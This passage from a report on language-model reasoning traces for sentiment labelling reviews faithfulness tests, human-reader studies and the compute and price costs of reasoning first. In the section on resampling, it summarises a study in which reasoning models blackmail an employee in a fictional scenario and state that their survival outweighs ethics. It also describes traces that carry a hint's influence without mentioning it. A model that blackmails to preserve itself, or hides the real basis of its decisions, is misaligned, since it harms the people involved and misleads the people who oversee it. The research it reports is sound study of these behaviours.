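Deciding whether a scientific paper is good enough to accept is probably the closest of the seven tasks to sentiment labeling, since it also requires one of two verdicts on a text. The models passed the test on 58% of the papers counted, but most papers were left out because the inserted argument opposed the model's own view less than half the time.

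### Deleting steps on SST-2

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, ran an editing test on sentiment itself. They had models reason step by step about SST-2 sentences, then deleted one reasoning sentence at a time and asked for the label again. They also tried keeping only one sentence. If a trace has $n$ steps and leads to label $y$, then

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[y_{-i} \neq y], \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[y_{i} = y]$$

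where $y_{-i}$ is the label without step $i$, $y_i$ is the label with step $i$ alone, and $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A trace that the model truly builds on should have high necessity and low sufficiency. These are some of the results on SST-2:

| Model | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% |
| Grok-4, reasoning | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Grok-4, non-reasoning | 7.2% | 89.7% |
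| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B | 39.8% | 44.3% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% |

For most of these models, the label rarely depended on any single step. For example, GPT-5.4 wrote five reasoning steps about the phrase "very, very slow", and deleting any one of them left the label negative.

Basu and Chakraborty present o4-mini as the best example of genuine reasoning, but its figures are hard to believe. With only two labels, a model guessing at random would repeat its earlier label about half the time. Given only one reasoning step, o4-mini repeated its earlier label 1.6% of the time. Either it reliably switched to the opposite label or, far more likely, many of its replies were blank or unreadable and were counted as changed labels.

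Other results in the study support the same conclusion. Kimi-K2.5 supposedly got 3% of SST-2 right when asked for the label alone, and 0% in a follow-up with three differently worded prompts. Random guessing would get about half right, and Guo and colleagues measured an F1 of 94.7% for the earlier Kimi-K2 answering directly, which casts doubt on Basu and Chakraborty's conclusion that the model can't classify without reasoning. In a printed example, MiniMax-M2.5 answers "positive" when the only reasoning step left is about the tone conveying frustration.

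A blank reply can raise the necessity score but can hardly lower it, so the low scores in the table are fairly reliable, while the high ones may be meaningless.

Low necessity may mean that a trace's sentences are redundant rather than decorative. The battery trace mentions that the battery failed within a week, and then that a device without power isn't much use. If either sentence is deleted, the other still supports "negative", so neither is necessary, though the model may be using both. Basu and Chakraborty reply that if a model has $k$ independent routes to its answer, necessity can be at most $1/k$, and that GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% would therefore require at least 1,000 routes. But their inequality implies *at most* 1,000. Two routes are enough to reduce necessity to zero, and the model always has one outside the trace, because it can read the review.

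The study's most useful experiment for the battery review used invented reviews. When a review gave a single clear opinion, necessity was 3% for Claude Opus, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 18% for gpt-oss-120b. When opinions conflicted, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, it rose to 35%, 28% and 30% respectively. So the steps may well matter more when a review is mixed. But when a model is almost evenly split between labels, any small change to the prompt can also flip its answer, and the study didn't control for this, for example by deleting a sentence of padding.

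Basu and Chakraborty also conclude that reinforcement learning makes traces faithful, but their evidence comes mainly from o4-mini and two R1 models that, judging by their sizes, are distilled versions. Han and colleagues compared versions of the same model and found that adding reinforcement learning after ordinary fine-tuning lowered the RFEval pass rate from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. Their comparison is better, although it does not involve sentiment.

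Editing a trace can also make it look more important than it is. Bhupatiraju (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared editing the text of a step with changing the model's activations at that step, on multi-step problems. For Qwen3-4B, 88.2% of steps appeared to affect the answer when the text was edited, compared with 76.9% when the activations were changed. The gap reached 20 percentage points on the easiest problems. One possible reason is that a model may follow a false statement inserted into its trace even if it didn't need the true one to reach its answer.

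### Letting the model rewrite the trace

Inserted text has another drawback, which is that the model would never have written it. Resampling avoids this. The tester keeps the trace up to some sentence, lets the model continue from there many times, and records the labels. Doing the same from just before the sentence and from just after it gives the sentence's effect. For a yes-or-no decision,

$$\text{effect}(s_i) = p(\text{yes} \mid s_1, \dots, s_i) - p(\text{yes} \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

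Suppose the battery trace begins "The writer praises the screen," and 60 of 100 continuations from that point end in "negative". When the trace also includes the sentence about the battery failing within a week, 95 of 100 do. That sentence raises the chance of "negative" by 35 percentage points, and the tester didn't have to write any of the reasoning.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in a fictional scenario where reasoning models can blackmail an employee. Inserting handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns had almost no effect on how often the models chose blackmail. When the researchers instead resampled until the model itself produced a sentence with that meaning, the effects were much larger, and in some cases blackmail stopped entirely. Testing only with handwritten sentences would therefore have underestimated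 how much the trace affected the models' choices.

The model can also restate a deleted idea later in the trace. If the tester removes the sentence about a device without power, the model may write two sentences later that a dead battery makes the thing useless. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea was gone from the whole trace, and counted how many attempts it took. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them made almost no difference to the decision, even though they read as reasons for it.

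They also used resampling to track the influence of hints that the model never mentions. They took 40 exam questions where a professor's wrong opinion had swayed a distilled R1 model. For each question, they chose a trace that didn't mention the professor and gave the model longer and longer pieces of it without the hint. The share of answers that matched the hint usually rose gradually as the piece grew, rather than jumping at a single sentence. This supports Zaman and Srivastava's claim that a trace can carry a hint's influence without mentioning the hint, and shows why a reader wouldn't notice, since each step is only slightly biased.

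In the experiment closest to sentiment labelling, Qwen3-8B read a résumé and decided whether to interview the candidate. Sentences calling the candidate overqualified pushed the decision towards "no". Sentences about strengths unrelated to the job, such as speaking two languages, often did the same, an effect few people would guess from reading the trace.

For that experiment, Macar and colleagues deliberately picked eight prompts on which the model's answer varied, with "yes" about 46% of the time on average. The method needs this variation, because if all 100 continuations of a review's trace end in "negative" from the first sentence on, every later sentence has an effect of zero. Resampling would therefore reveal the most about mixed reviews and little about easy ones. It also takes a lot of compute, since 100 continuations from each sentence of a ten-sentence trace come to 1,000 runs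 for one review.

### Testing a short explanation

A label-first explanation can't have produced the label, but it can still make a claim that someone can check. If a model says that "died" decided the label, the tester can replace the word with "[REDACTED]" and ask again. Or the tester can ask for a counterfactual, which is an edited review that would get the opposite label, and see whether it does. The score for counterfactuals is the flip rate,

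$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{N_{\text{flipped}}}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of reviews that the model edited and $N_{\text{flipped}}$ counts the edited versions that it labels differently from the originals.

For the battery review, a model might offer "The screen is superb, and the battery lasts for days." If the model labels this positive, the explanation passes. The model has to do this second labelling in a new conversation. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) reports that leaving the original label and instructions in the context significantly changes the result, and *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) also calls for a new context.

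*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) introduced these checks for language models' own explanations. On IMDB film reviews, the most faithful explanations were counterfactuals for Llama 2, lists of important words for Mistral 7B, and reviews that the model had redacted itself for Falcon 40B. The models could answer "unknown", which matters because a redacted review may have no sentiment left to classify.

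The second 2024 study, *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024), did not offer that option. It used 200 short excerpts from film reviews and allowed only "positive" or "negative". Even with every word of an excerpt masked, the label changed only half the time. Because the model had to pick one of the two labels, an unchanged label after masking is weak evidence about whether the masked words mattered.

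Their counterfactuals did much better. The edited excerpt flipped the label in 39% of cases for Gemma 2B, 95% for Gemma 7B and 94% for Llama 3 8B. When the same three models sorted food recall notices by type of hazard, the rates were only 11%, 41% and 29%. For instance, Llama would replace "salmonella" with "e. coli", which is a different germ but the same type of hazard. Sentiment seems to be an unusually easy case for this test, perhaps because it has obvious opposites.

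Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, repeated the test with ten models on reviews from the same film collection. They used a plain request for an edited review, a request in the same conversation as the original label, and a request that first had the model list the words behind its label. These are the flip rates for six of the models:

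| Model | Plain request | Same conversation | Words first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.0% | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9% | 96.5% | 93.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.4% | 96.0% | 89.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.8% | 75.4% | 80.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 92.0% | 93.5% | 82.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 94.0% | 84.9% | 82.9% |

Randl and colleagues also asked for the counterfactual in the same conversation. They found 94% for Llama 3 8B, close to the 96.5% here, which supports the result. The smallest models fail almost completely.

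Kalyvas and colleagues say that listing the words first makes the counterfactuals less faithful. Compared with the plain request, it lowered the flip rate for the three largest Qwen models but raised it for all four Llama models. It more consistently brought the edits closer to the passages people had marked as important. So this kind of prompt can make an explanation more like a human's without making it more faithful to the model.

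A model can get a high flip rate without any self-knowledge. Anyone who speaks English can turn a negative review into a positive one by changing "terrible" to "great", and most classifiers will change their label to match. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass by imitating people well in both steps. In Randl and colleagues' masking test, the phrases that people had marked did about as well as the larger models' own counterfactuals. A flip shows that the edited words matter to the label, but not that the model found them by examining how it works.

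These checks also can't test an argument such as "the complaint outweighs the praise", because a tester can't remove it the way they can remove a word like "died". Madsen and colleagues warn against trusting free-form explanations more just because they can't be tested this way.

### What carries over to sentiment

None of these tests can be checked against traces already known to be faithful or unfaithful. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to provide such a set by having two experts label over 1,000 traces on logic, facts, maths and biology. The experts marked about 23% of the traces with correct answers as unfaithful, and 52% of those with wrong answers. But they relied on visible signs such as skipped steps, and a model can carry out a step internally without writing it down, so their labels can't settle which of the other tests is right.

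The evidence suggests that the label doesn't need the trace on easy reviews. Deleting a step rarely changed the SST-2 labels of GPT-5.4 or Grok-4. Having GPT-5.2 classify directly instead of writing a long trace amounts to deleting the whole trace, and it changed at most about one SST-2 label in ten. The trace may still be accurate. For example, a trace that says a customer is annoyed about a battery may name exactly what the model responded to in the review and still score near zero on a deletion test.

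A better check would be to edit the clause about the battery in the review itself. If the trace gives the battery as the reason for the label, the tester can rewrite that clause so that the battery lasts for days, leave the part about the screen unchanged, and classify the review again without the old trace. This is the counterfactual test, with the trace used to choose the edit. It would catch the "died" detector from the first section if the tester also tried "the battery failed within a week", which keeps the complaint but drops the word "died".

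For mixed reviews, the trace probably has more influence on the label, judging by the tests on invented reviews with conflicting opinions and on résumé decisions. The acknowledgement rates from hint tests are the hardest of these results to apply to sentiment labels. With the same judge, they ranged from 36% to 79% depending on the hint, and nobody knows where a star rating would fall. Its rate might be high, since a rating, unlike a leaked answer key, is a legitimate reason for a sentiment label. Even then, the large gap between traces and replies suggests that a user who sees only the final explanation would often see no mention of the rating.

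## Do people understand a label better when they see the trace?

Even a faithful trace doesn't help someone who can't follow it. The easiest way to find out whether readers understand a trace is to ask them. A harder test is to have them predict what the model will do with another text, or find a mistake in its reasoning. For someone who uses the labels, the most important test is whether readers accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. Readers can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

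The experiments with written traces used exam problems, puzzles, hiring decisions and moral scenarios. Two earlier experiments used sentiment, but their readers saw highlighted words and similar explanations of older classifiers. Applying either set of results to sentiment traces therefore involves some guesswork.

### What readers say about raw traces

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, give the fuller account of the reader study described in the first section. Each question listed dated facts about a person's career and asked, for example, where else that person worked while employed at a certain university. One group of 25 people read DeepSeek-R1's raw traces. Three other groups of 25 read summaries of those traces, explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards, or short traces that a program assembled by naming the time relation and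 copying out the relevant fact. These are some of their ratings on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Statement or question | Raw trace | Summary | Later explanation | Assembled by a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| It helped me understand why the model concluded what it did | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| How mentally demanding was the task? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
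| How frustrated were you? | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

Raw traces got the worst rating in every row. Bhambri and colleagues report significance tests only for the gap between raw traces and the program's traces, but the gap between raw traces and summaries is about as large, so it is probably real too.

The second row is a somewhat doubtful measure of how well readers understood why the model reached its conclusion, because they gave the highest rating to text that no model had written. They were evidently rating how well the text justified the answer. The "faithfulness" ratings are impressions of the same kind. R1's traces came only from questions it had answered correctly, so the ratings don't measure which format would help a reader catch a wrong answer.

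One problem with raw traces is how much of them is rechecking. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) gave R1 a word problem about someone who sells hair clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. About 65% of the steps in its trace checked or refined the answer. For a question about the number of years between two events in a history passage, the share was 88%.

Felder and colleagues built two interactive displays that divide a trace into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the answer. Each phase has a one-sentence summary, and readers can click through to the original text. Eighteen people used both displays and the raw text, with a different problem for each format. On a scale from 0 to 2, their descriptions of the model's strategy had a median score of 1.5 with either display and 1.0 with the raw text. All but one preferred a display to the raw text.

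The displays didn't help people judge whether the answer was correct. Seventeen of the 18 got this right with the raw text, and 17 and 16 with the two displays. The problems were easy enough for people to check for themselves, which is also true of most reviews. The displays didn't clearly save time either. The better descriptions may be due more to the displays' summaries, which the raw text didn't have, than to their graphics. Testing a plain page of summaries as well would have been useful.

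### Predicting what the model will do

Researchers call a model simulatable if people can predict its output. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two ways to test this. In forward simulation, a person sees a text and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees a text, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an edited version of the text.

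Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both kinds of test on film-review sentiment. The classifier was a small neural network that labelled about 81% of the excerpts correctly. A reader could predict most of its labels by judging the reviews, so Hase and Bansal chose equal numbers of excerpts with right and wrong labels. In the forward test, they showed explanations only for separate example reviews, so that no explanation could reveal the answer.

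The participants were 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. They made predictions first without explanations and then with one of five kinds: lists of words with weights, rules, similar reviews, edits that would flip the label, or a combination of all four.

The classifier labelled one excerpt, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two," as positive. The label stayed positive when "mostly just bothers" replaced "pretty much sucks". A list of word weights showed that the classifier was responding mainly to "funny" and "moment". People got five of six predictions right with this list or a similar review, compared with three of six beforehand.

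That example isn't typical. Across all the film reviews, participants predicted about 63% of the labels correctly without explanations. The five kinds of explanation changed this by between −1.9 and +3.8 percentage points, with margins of error of about 10 points or more. None clearly helped, although the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Explanations based on similar cases did improve counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points when Hase and Bansal pooled the film reviews with a second task about people's incomes.

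Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the classifier's output. Higher ratings didn't reliably go with better predictions, which is a good reason not to treat the ratings in the Bhambri study as a measure of how well readers understood the model.

A later experiment, in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), tested whether people can tell how the steps of a written trace depend on each other. In each of 50 questions, 80 participants had to pick which of four earlier steps, if removed, would make the model write a different later step. The paper concludes that people misread these dependencies. Readers assume that a step follows from whichever earlier one would justify it, but the model may have produced it from something else.

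Neither experiment tested whether a written trace helps people predict sentiment labels. To find out, researchers could show readers a review with its label and trace, then ask what label the model would give an edited version, such as the battery review without the word "died". The test would need many edited reviews where the model's label differs from the one a person would give. A language model would cost less than human readers, but it might predict the labels from the reviews alone.

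### Finding a flaw in the reasoning

Readers' preferences are also a poor guide to which format helps them find mistakes. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had 50 people compare six formats on arithmetic, factual questions and logic. GPT-5 wrote all the reasoning, and the researchers planted a single error in some of it. Participants preferred formats that first set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at noticing and locating errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. The formats they preferred also led to more false alarms.

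This seems to conflict with the ReTrace result, where people did better with more structure, but the reasoning Lim and colleagues used averaged fewer than four steps. Adding a plan to such a short trace mostly gives readers more text to check, though dividing a long trace into sections can help them get an overview. For an easy review, a few plain sentences are probably better than a plan with subheadings.

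The type of flaw matters as well. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one explanation each. It came with an image, a description of someone's behavior and a verdict on whether that behavior was acceptable. Some explanations were sound, and the rest left out an important step, contradicted themselves or invented a detail. These are the percentages of people who said that the reasoning contained an error:

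| Explanation | Said there was an error |
|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

People missed most of the omissions, even though they could see the image and description and were asked directly about errors. Omissions are harder to define than contradictions, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that some missing steps may have seemed too obvious to mention.

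The omission result matters for sentiment because a trace can be accurate in everything it mentions and still omit the part of the review that favors another label. For instance, R1's trace for the "Got duped" review doesn't discuss whether the label could be positive. Readers of a short review may notice such an omission more easily than the participants in this study did, but with a page of customer feedback they would have to reread the whole text to find what the trace omitted.

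Park and colleagues also varied how confident the explanations sounded. When the explanations used hedges such as "might" and "perhaps", 50.4% of people reported an error, compared with 40.5% when they used words like "definitely" and "obvious". The researchers conclude that a confident tone makes people scrutinize explanations less. But these percentages appear to include explanations without flaws, since they average well below the roughly 58% for flawed explanations alone, so some of the drop may come from fewer people reporting errors that weren't there. Tone barely affected how much people agreed with the verdict or trusted the system.

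People who missed a flaw in an explanation agreed with the verdict and trusted the system about as much as people who read a sound one. Missing the flaw may not have caused the agreement, because people who already agree with a verdict may read the argument for it less carefully.

### Accepting the right labels and rejecting the wrong ones

The largest of these experiments on sentiment is *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020; a different Bansal from Hase's co-author). Participants decided whether beer and book reviews were mostly positive or mostly negative. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's label and confidence score, and some also saw highlighted words or phrases as an explanation. Each condition had about 100 people. The researchers chose 50 reviews from each collection so that the AI was right on 84% of them, about as often as people were.

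On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right. With the AI's label and confidence score, they got 89% right, which was also better than the AI alone. With highlights for the predicted label added, they got 88% right. The highlights made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Phrases picked by one of the researchers didn't significantly improve on the AI's highlights.

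On the book reviews, though, people did about 5% better with highlights than with the confidence score alone when the AI was wrong. People working alone correctly labeled most of the book reviews that the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing it make obvious errors, which they could notice because the interface told them after every review whether they had been right.

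The study also tested written reasons, but on questions from a law school admission test rather than on sentiment. Participants saw justifications of one or two sentences, based on a preparation book. These didn't improve overall accuracy either, and they lowered accuracy on questions the AI got wrong.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports a similar effect with a modern reasoning model. In a simulated hiring task, 752 people predicted whether candidates would be hired, first alone and then after seeing a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the model both had ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, which counted more than either of the others. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating.

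| Outcome | No reasoning shown | Brief reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, person knows more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from the extra information | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

People agreed with the AI more when they saw its reasoning, even when they had important information that it lacked. Brief reasoning had almost the same effect as long reasoning, so the length doesn't seem to have persuaded them. The long version gave three lines of argument for the recommendation, and the brief version gave only the first. Both were edited from the model's reasoning, so neither group read a raw trace full of backtracking.

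The last row somewhat overstates the harm, because reasoning made people slightly more accurate on the first 20 candidates, when following the AI was a good idea, which left less room for improvement on the next 20. Still, the agreement figures are worrying for anyone who has information the model lacks. For example, a support agent may know that the customer in the battery review has already returned the phone. If the model labels the review positive and gives a sensible argument about the screen, the agent may give too little weight to the return.

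Agreeing more often is fine if the extra agreement is mostly with correct answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this by having people judge R1's answers to difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems. The participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong.

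One group saw only the answer. Others also saw the raw trace, a summary of it, an explanation arguing that the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against it. These percentages, rounded, follow from the precision, recall and accuracy that the study reports:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Raw trace | 76% | 55% |
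| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Raw traces don't fit very well with Palod and colleagues' description of traces and one-sided explanations as "persuasive but not informative". People who read a trace accepted right answers 15 percentage points more often than people who saw only the answer, and wrong answers only 2 points more often. Their judgments were correct 60.4% of the time, compared with 53.8% for people who saw only the answer and 60.4% for people who saw arguments on both sides.

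The paper's main measure is false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{N_{\text{accepted and wrong}}}{N_{\text{accepted}}}$$

The researchers write in the introduction that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased how often people accepted wrong answers. In their results, however, that rate was highest with the answer alone, at 47.3%, and fell to 41.9% with the raw trace. They attribute the high baseline to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but all the groups had that limitation. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the small differences between groups are weak evidence. The results seem to show that traces helped people recognize right answers but not catch wrong ones.

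Readers of the raw trace also did at least as well here as readers of its summary, although readers in the Bhambri study much preferred summaries. Trace readers judged the answers as accurately as any group, but participants rated traces and summaries the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer.

This later work, most clearly the hiring experiment, supports Bansal and colleagues' main finding that an explanation can increase agreement even when the AI is wrong. Some evidence also supports presenting both sides. In a pilot with beer reviews, highlights for both labels misled people less than highlights for the predicted label alone, and Palod and colleagues found that people were least likely to accept wrong answers when they saw both arguments. But their results also suggest that an explanation can improve judgment when people can't assess the answer themselves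 and have no confidence score.

People judging a review are in a very different position from the readers in that experiment, because they can read the review and form their own opinion. The model is also right much more often. Suppose it labels 950 of 1,000 easy reviews correctly, and readers accept labels at the rates in the raw-trace row. They would reject about 22 of the 50 wrong labels, but also 228 of the 950 right ones. Readers would surely reject fewer labels if they knew the model was usually right, and they would judge reviews better than exam problems. Even so, having people read traces to catch rare mistakes could easily make a good set of labels worse.

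Evidence from everyday use is mixed. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied how people responded to AI answers in two large collections of real conversations. In one, reasoning traces were more closely associated with users disputing the answer than with users asking for support or confirmation. In the other, the reverse was true. The collections differ in their users and models, and we can't tell from a conversation log whether anyone read the trace.

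### What an expert might get from a trace

A person auditing a labelling system has a different job from a reader deciding whether to accept one label. The auditor can use a trace to form a suspicion, then check it against the reviews, the annotators or the prompt.

Traces are most promising as a way to find out whether a model relies on the examples in its prompt. An auditor who read R1's trace for the SanDisk review as well as the short explanation would know which example to change. That is a single case, but Young's hint tests on exam questions gave a similar result, since the replies alone usually didn't mention the hint. Hints differ from examples, but an auditor looking for outside influences should evidently read more than the reply.

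Traces may also expose unclear label definitions. R1's argument about the GoPro review raises the question of whether a second-hand complaint should count as negative, and GPT-4o's trace for the sentence about offices in Honolulu raises the question of whether a routine business fact can be good news. So far these are just examples that researchers noticed while explaining errors. To test this properly, researchers would have to rewrite the definitions in response to such traces and measure whether annotators then agreed more often.

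For disputed labels, a trace can supply an argument that the annotators overlooked, such as GPT-4o's point that the airline's seats had increased faster than its passengers. But since a model can argue for almost any label, a persuasive trace shouldn't settle a dispute. It would be safer to ask for the best case for each label. Palod and colleagues' results give that approach some support, though their participants weren't experts and the arguments came after the answer, so they weren't traces.

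Before their main study, Felder and colleagues tried early versions of their displays on four experts, three in machine learning and one in visualization. All four started with the summaries and opened the details selectively. That is a sensible way to read a long trace, but an auditor who reads only the summary could miss a detail like the SanDisk comparison.

Reading every trace soon becomes impractical as the number of reviews grows. The SanDisk trace is roughly 550 words long and takes over two minutes to read at an ordinary pace. People in the Bansal study needed about 17 seconds to read and label a whole review. An auditor could read fifty traces of that length in about two hours, which is reasonable for a set of disputed reviews, but 5,000 would take more than a month of full-time work.

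## How much more compute does a label cost when the model reasons first?

The model uses compute to write a trace for every review, including the thousands that nobody will ever open. People then spend time only on the traces they read.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 820 tokens in reply to the SanDisk review, with about 730 in the reasoning trace and 90 in the structured answer, which contains the label and a short explanation. A bare label takes about five tokens, so R1 wrote about 164 times as many. Total compute increases by much less than that, because the model has to read the review in both cases.

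### Reading is quick, writing is slow

A model can read a whole prompt at once. All the tokens are already there, so the chip processes them side by side in one pass through the network. Writing is slower because the model has to settle on each token before it can start computing the next, so a reply of 820 tokens takes about 820 passes, one after another. The time for one review is roughly

$$t \approx t_{\text{read}} + n_{\text{out}} \times t_{\text{step}}$$

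where $n_{\text{out}}$ is the number of tokens the model writes and $t_{\text{step}}$ is the time for one pass.

Suppose a model takes 0.3 seconds to read the prompt and 0.01 seconds to write each token (both numbers are invented). A bare label then takes 0.35 seconds, a label with a short explanation takes 1.2 seconds, and a reasoning trace with its answer takes 8.5 seconds. If the model writes the label before the explanation, the user can see the label after about 0.35 seconds, while the model writes the explanation. A reasoning trace comes before the label, so the user waits nearly the full 8.5 seconds to see it.

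Larger models take longer per step because the chip must fetch more parameters from memory on every pass. Huang and Wang ran four distilled R1 models on one graphics card. With no examples in the prompt, labeling an Amazon review took 2.56 seconds with the 8-billion-parameter model, 6.14 with the 14-billion, 9.66 with the 32-billion and 21.96 with the 70-billion. The largest model has nearly nine times as many parameters as the smallest and took nearly nine times as long. These ratios match partly by luck, because the models' traces probably differed in length.

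The amount of arithmetic is easier to estimate than the time. For every token it reads or writes, a model does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, with each parameter it uses. Many large models use only some of their parameters on any one token, and these are called the active parameters. The total is

$$C \approx 2\,(N_{\text{in}}\, n_{\text{in}} + N_{\text{out}}\, n_{\text{out}})$$

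where $n_{\text{in}}$ is the number of tokens in the prompt, and $N_{\text{in}}$ and $N_{\text{out}}$ are the active parameters for reading and writing. In most models the two are equal. DeepSeek (2026) built V4.1 Flash differently, with 552 billion parameters in all, of which 8 billion are active for input and 16 billion for output.

With a 200-token prompt, V4.1 Flash would need about 3.4 trillion operations for a bare label, 6.1 trillion for a label and explanation, and 29.4 trillion for an 820-token reply. The trace makes the arithmetic about nine times larger. (The rule leaves out the work of looking back over earlier tokens, which adds little when the text is this short.)

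When the model reasons first, the price of a label rises more steeply than the arithmetic. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) reports off-peak prices of 1 yuan per million input tokens and 4 yuan per million output tokens. An output token therefore costs four times as much as an input token, though it needs only twice the arithmetic. This is probably partly because writing uses the chip less efficiently than reading. The chip fetches the model's parameters once to read the whole prompt, but has to fetch them again for each token it writes. Providers reduce this inefficiency by processing many customers' replies together.

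### The bill for a million reviews

OpenAI multiplies the number of tokens in each category by that category's price and adds up the results, and DeepSeek charges in the same way. For $R$ reviews,

$$\text{bill} = R\,(n_{\text{in}}\, p_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}\, p_{\text{out}})$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per token.

OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists V4 Pro at $0.66 and $1.98 outside peak hours, and twice that during them. These are the bills for a million reviews with 200 tokens of prompt each, about enough for short instructions and an Amazon review:

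| Reply | Output tokens | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Pro, off-peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 5 | $1,800 | $450 | $142 |
| Label and explanation | 90 | $5,200 | $1,300 | $310 |
| Trace, label and explanation | 820 | $34,400 | $8,600 | $1,756 |

Reasoning first makes the bill about 19 times larger with either OpenAI model and 12 times larger with V4 Pro. The increase is greater with OpenAI because it charges five times as much for output as for input, while DeepSeek charges three times as much. With V4.1 Flash, the same million reviews would cost 220 yuan for labels alone and 3,480 yuan with traces, about 16 times as much. For someone who already pays for short explanations, the bill would be about six or seven times larger with the models in the table.

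The table counts reasoning tokens as output and uses R1's reply length for every model, though newer models may write more or less. Astra users can't reliably get the label-only replies in the first row, because they can't turn its reasoning off. V4 Pro reasons by default, so a developer who wants only labels and overlooks the setting could pay for a million traces.

DeepSeek announced in September 2026 that it would send all V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash, which would have removed V4 Pro from this comparison. Its *Change Log* (2026) records that it kept V4 Pro available after users asked for it, with billing unchanged.

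The ratio depends heavily on prompt length. With fifty labelled examples, a prompt in Huang and Wang's Amazon test was about 3,600 tokens. At Astra's prices, a million labels would cost $29,000 without traces and $61,600 with them, only about twice as much, because the examples make up most of the bill. But OpenAI charges $0.40 per million tokens for input it has recently processed and stored. If the examples qualify for that price, the ratio rises back to about 11.

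DeepSeek used to charge more per token for its reasoning model. When it sold R1 alongside its base model V3, an earlier version of DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed R1 at $0.55 for input and $2.19 for output, roughly double V3's $0.27 and $1.10. R1's trace was billed as output, at the same price per token as its answer. A million bare labels from V3 would have cost about $60, and a million R1 replies about $1,900, or 32 times as much. DeepSeek now charges the same price per token whether thinking is on or off, so the whole difference in cost comes from the number of tokens. A million replies with reasoning from V4 Pro, its larger model, still cost nearly as much as R1's did, at $1,756, and twice that at peak hours, about $3,500.

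### Seconds per review

Huang and Wang timed R1 and GPT-4o on the same texts. The Amazon times are for prompts with no examples, and the other two are for prompts with the number of examples at which each model scored best.

| Dataset | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 7.83 s | 1.70 s | 4.6 |
| IMDB film reviews | 20.14 s | 2.64 s | 7.6 |
| GoEmotions comments | 28.79 s | 1.43 s | 20.1 |

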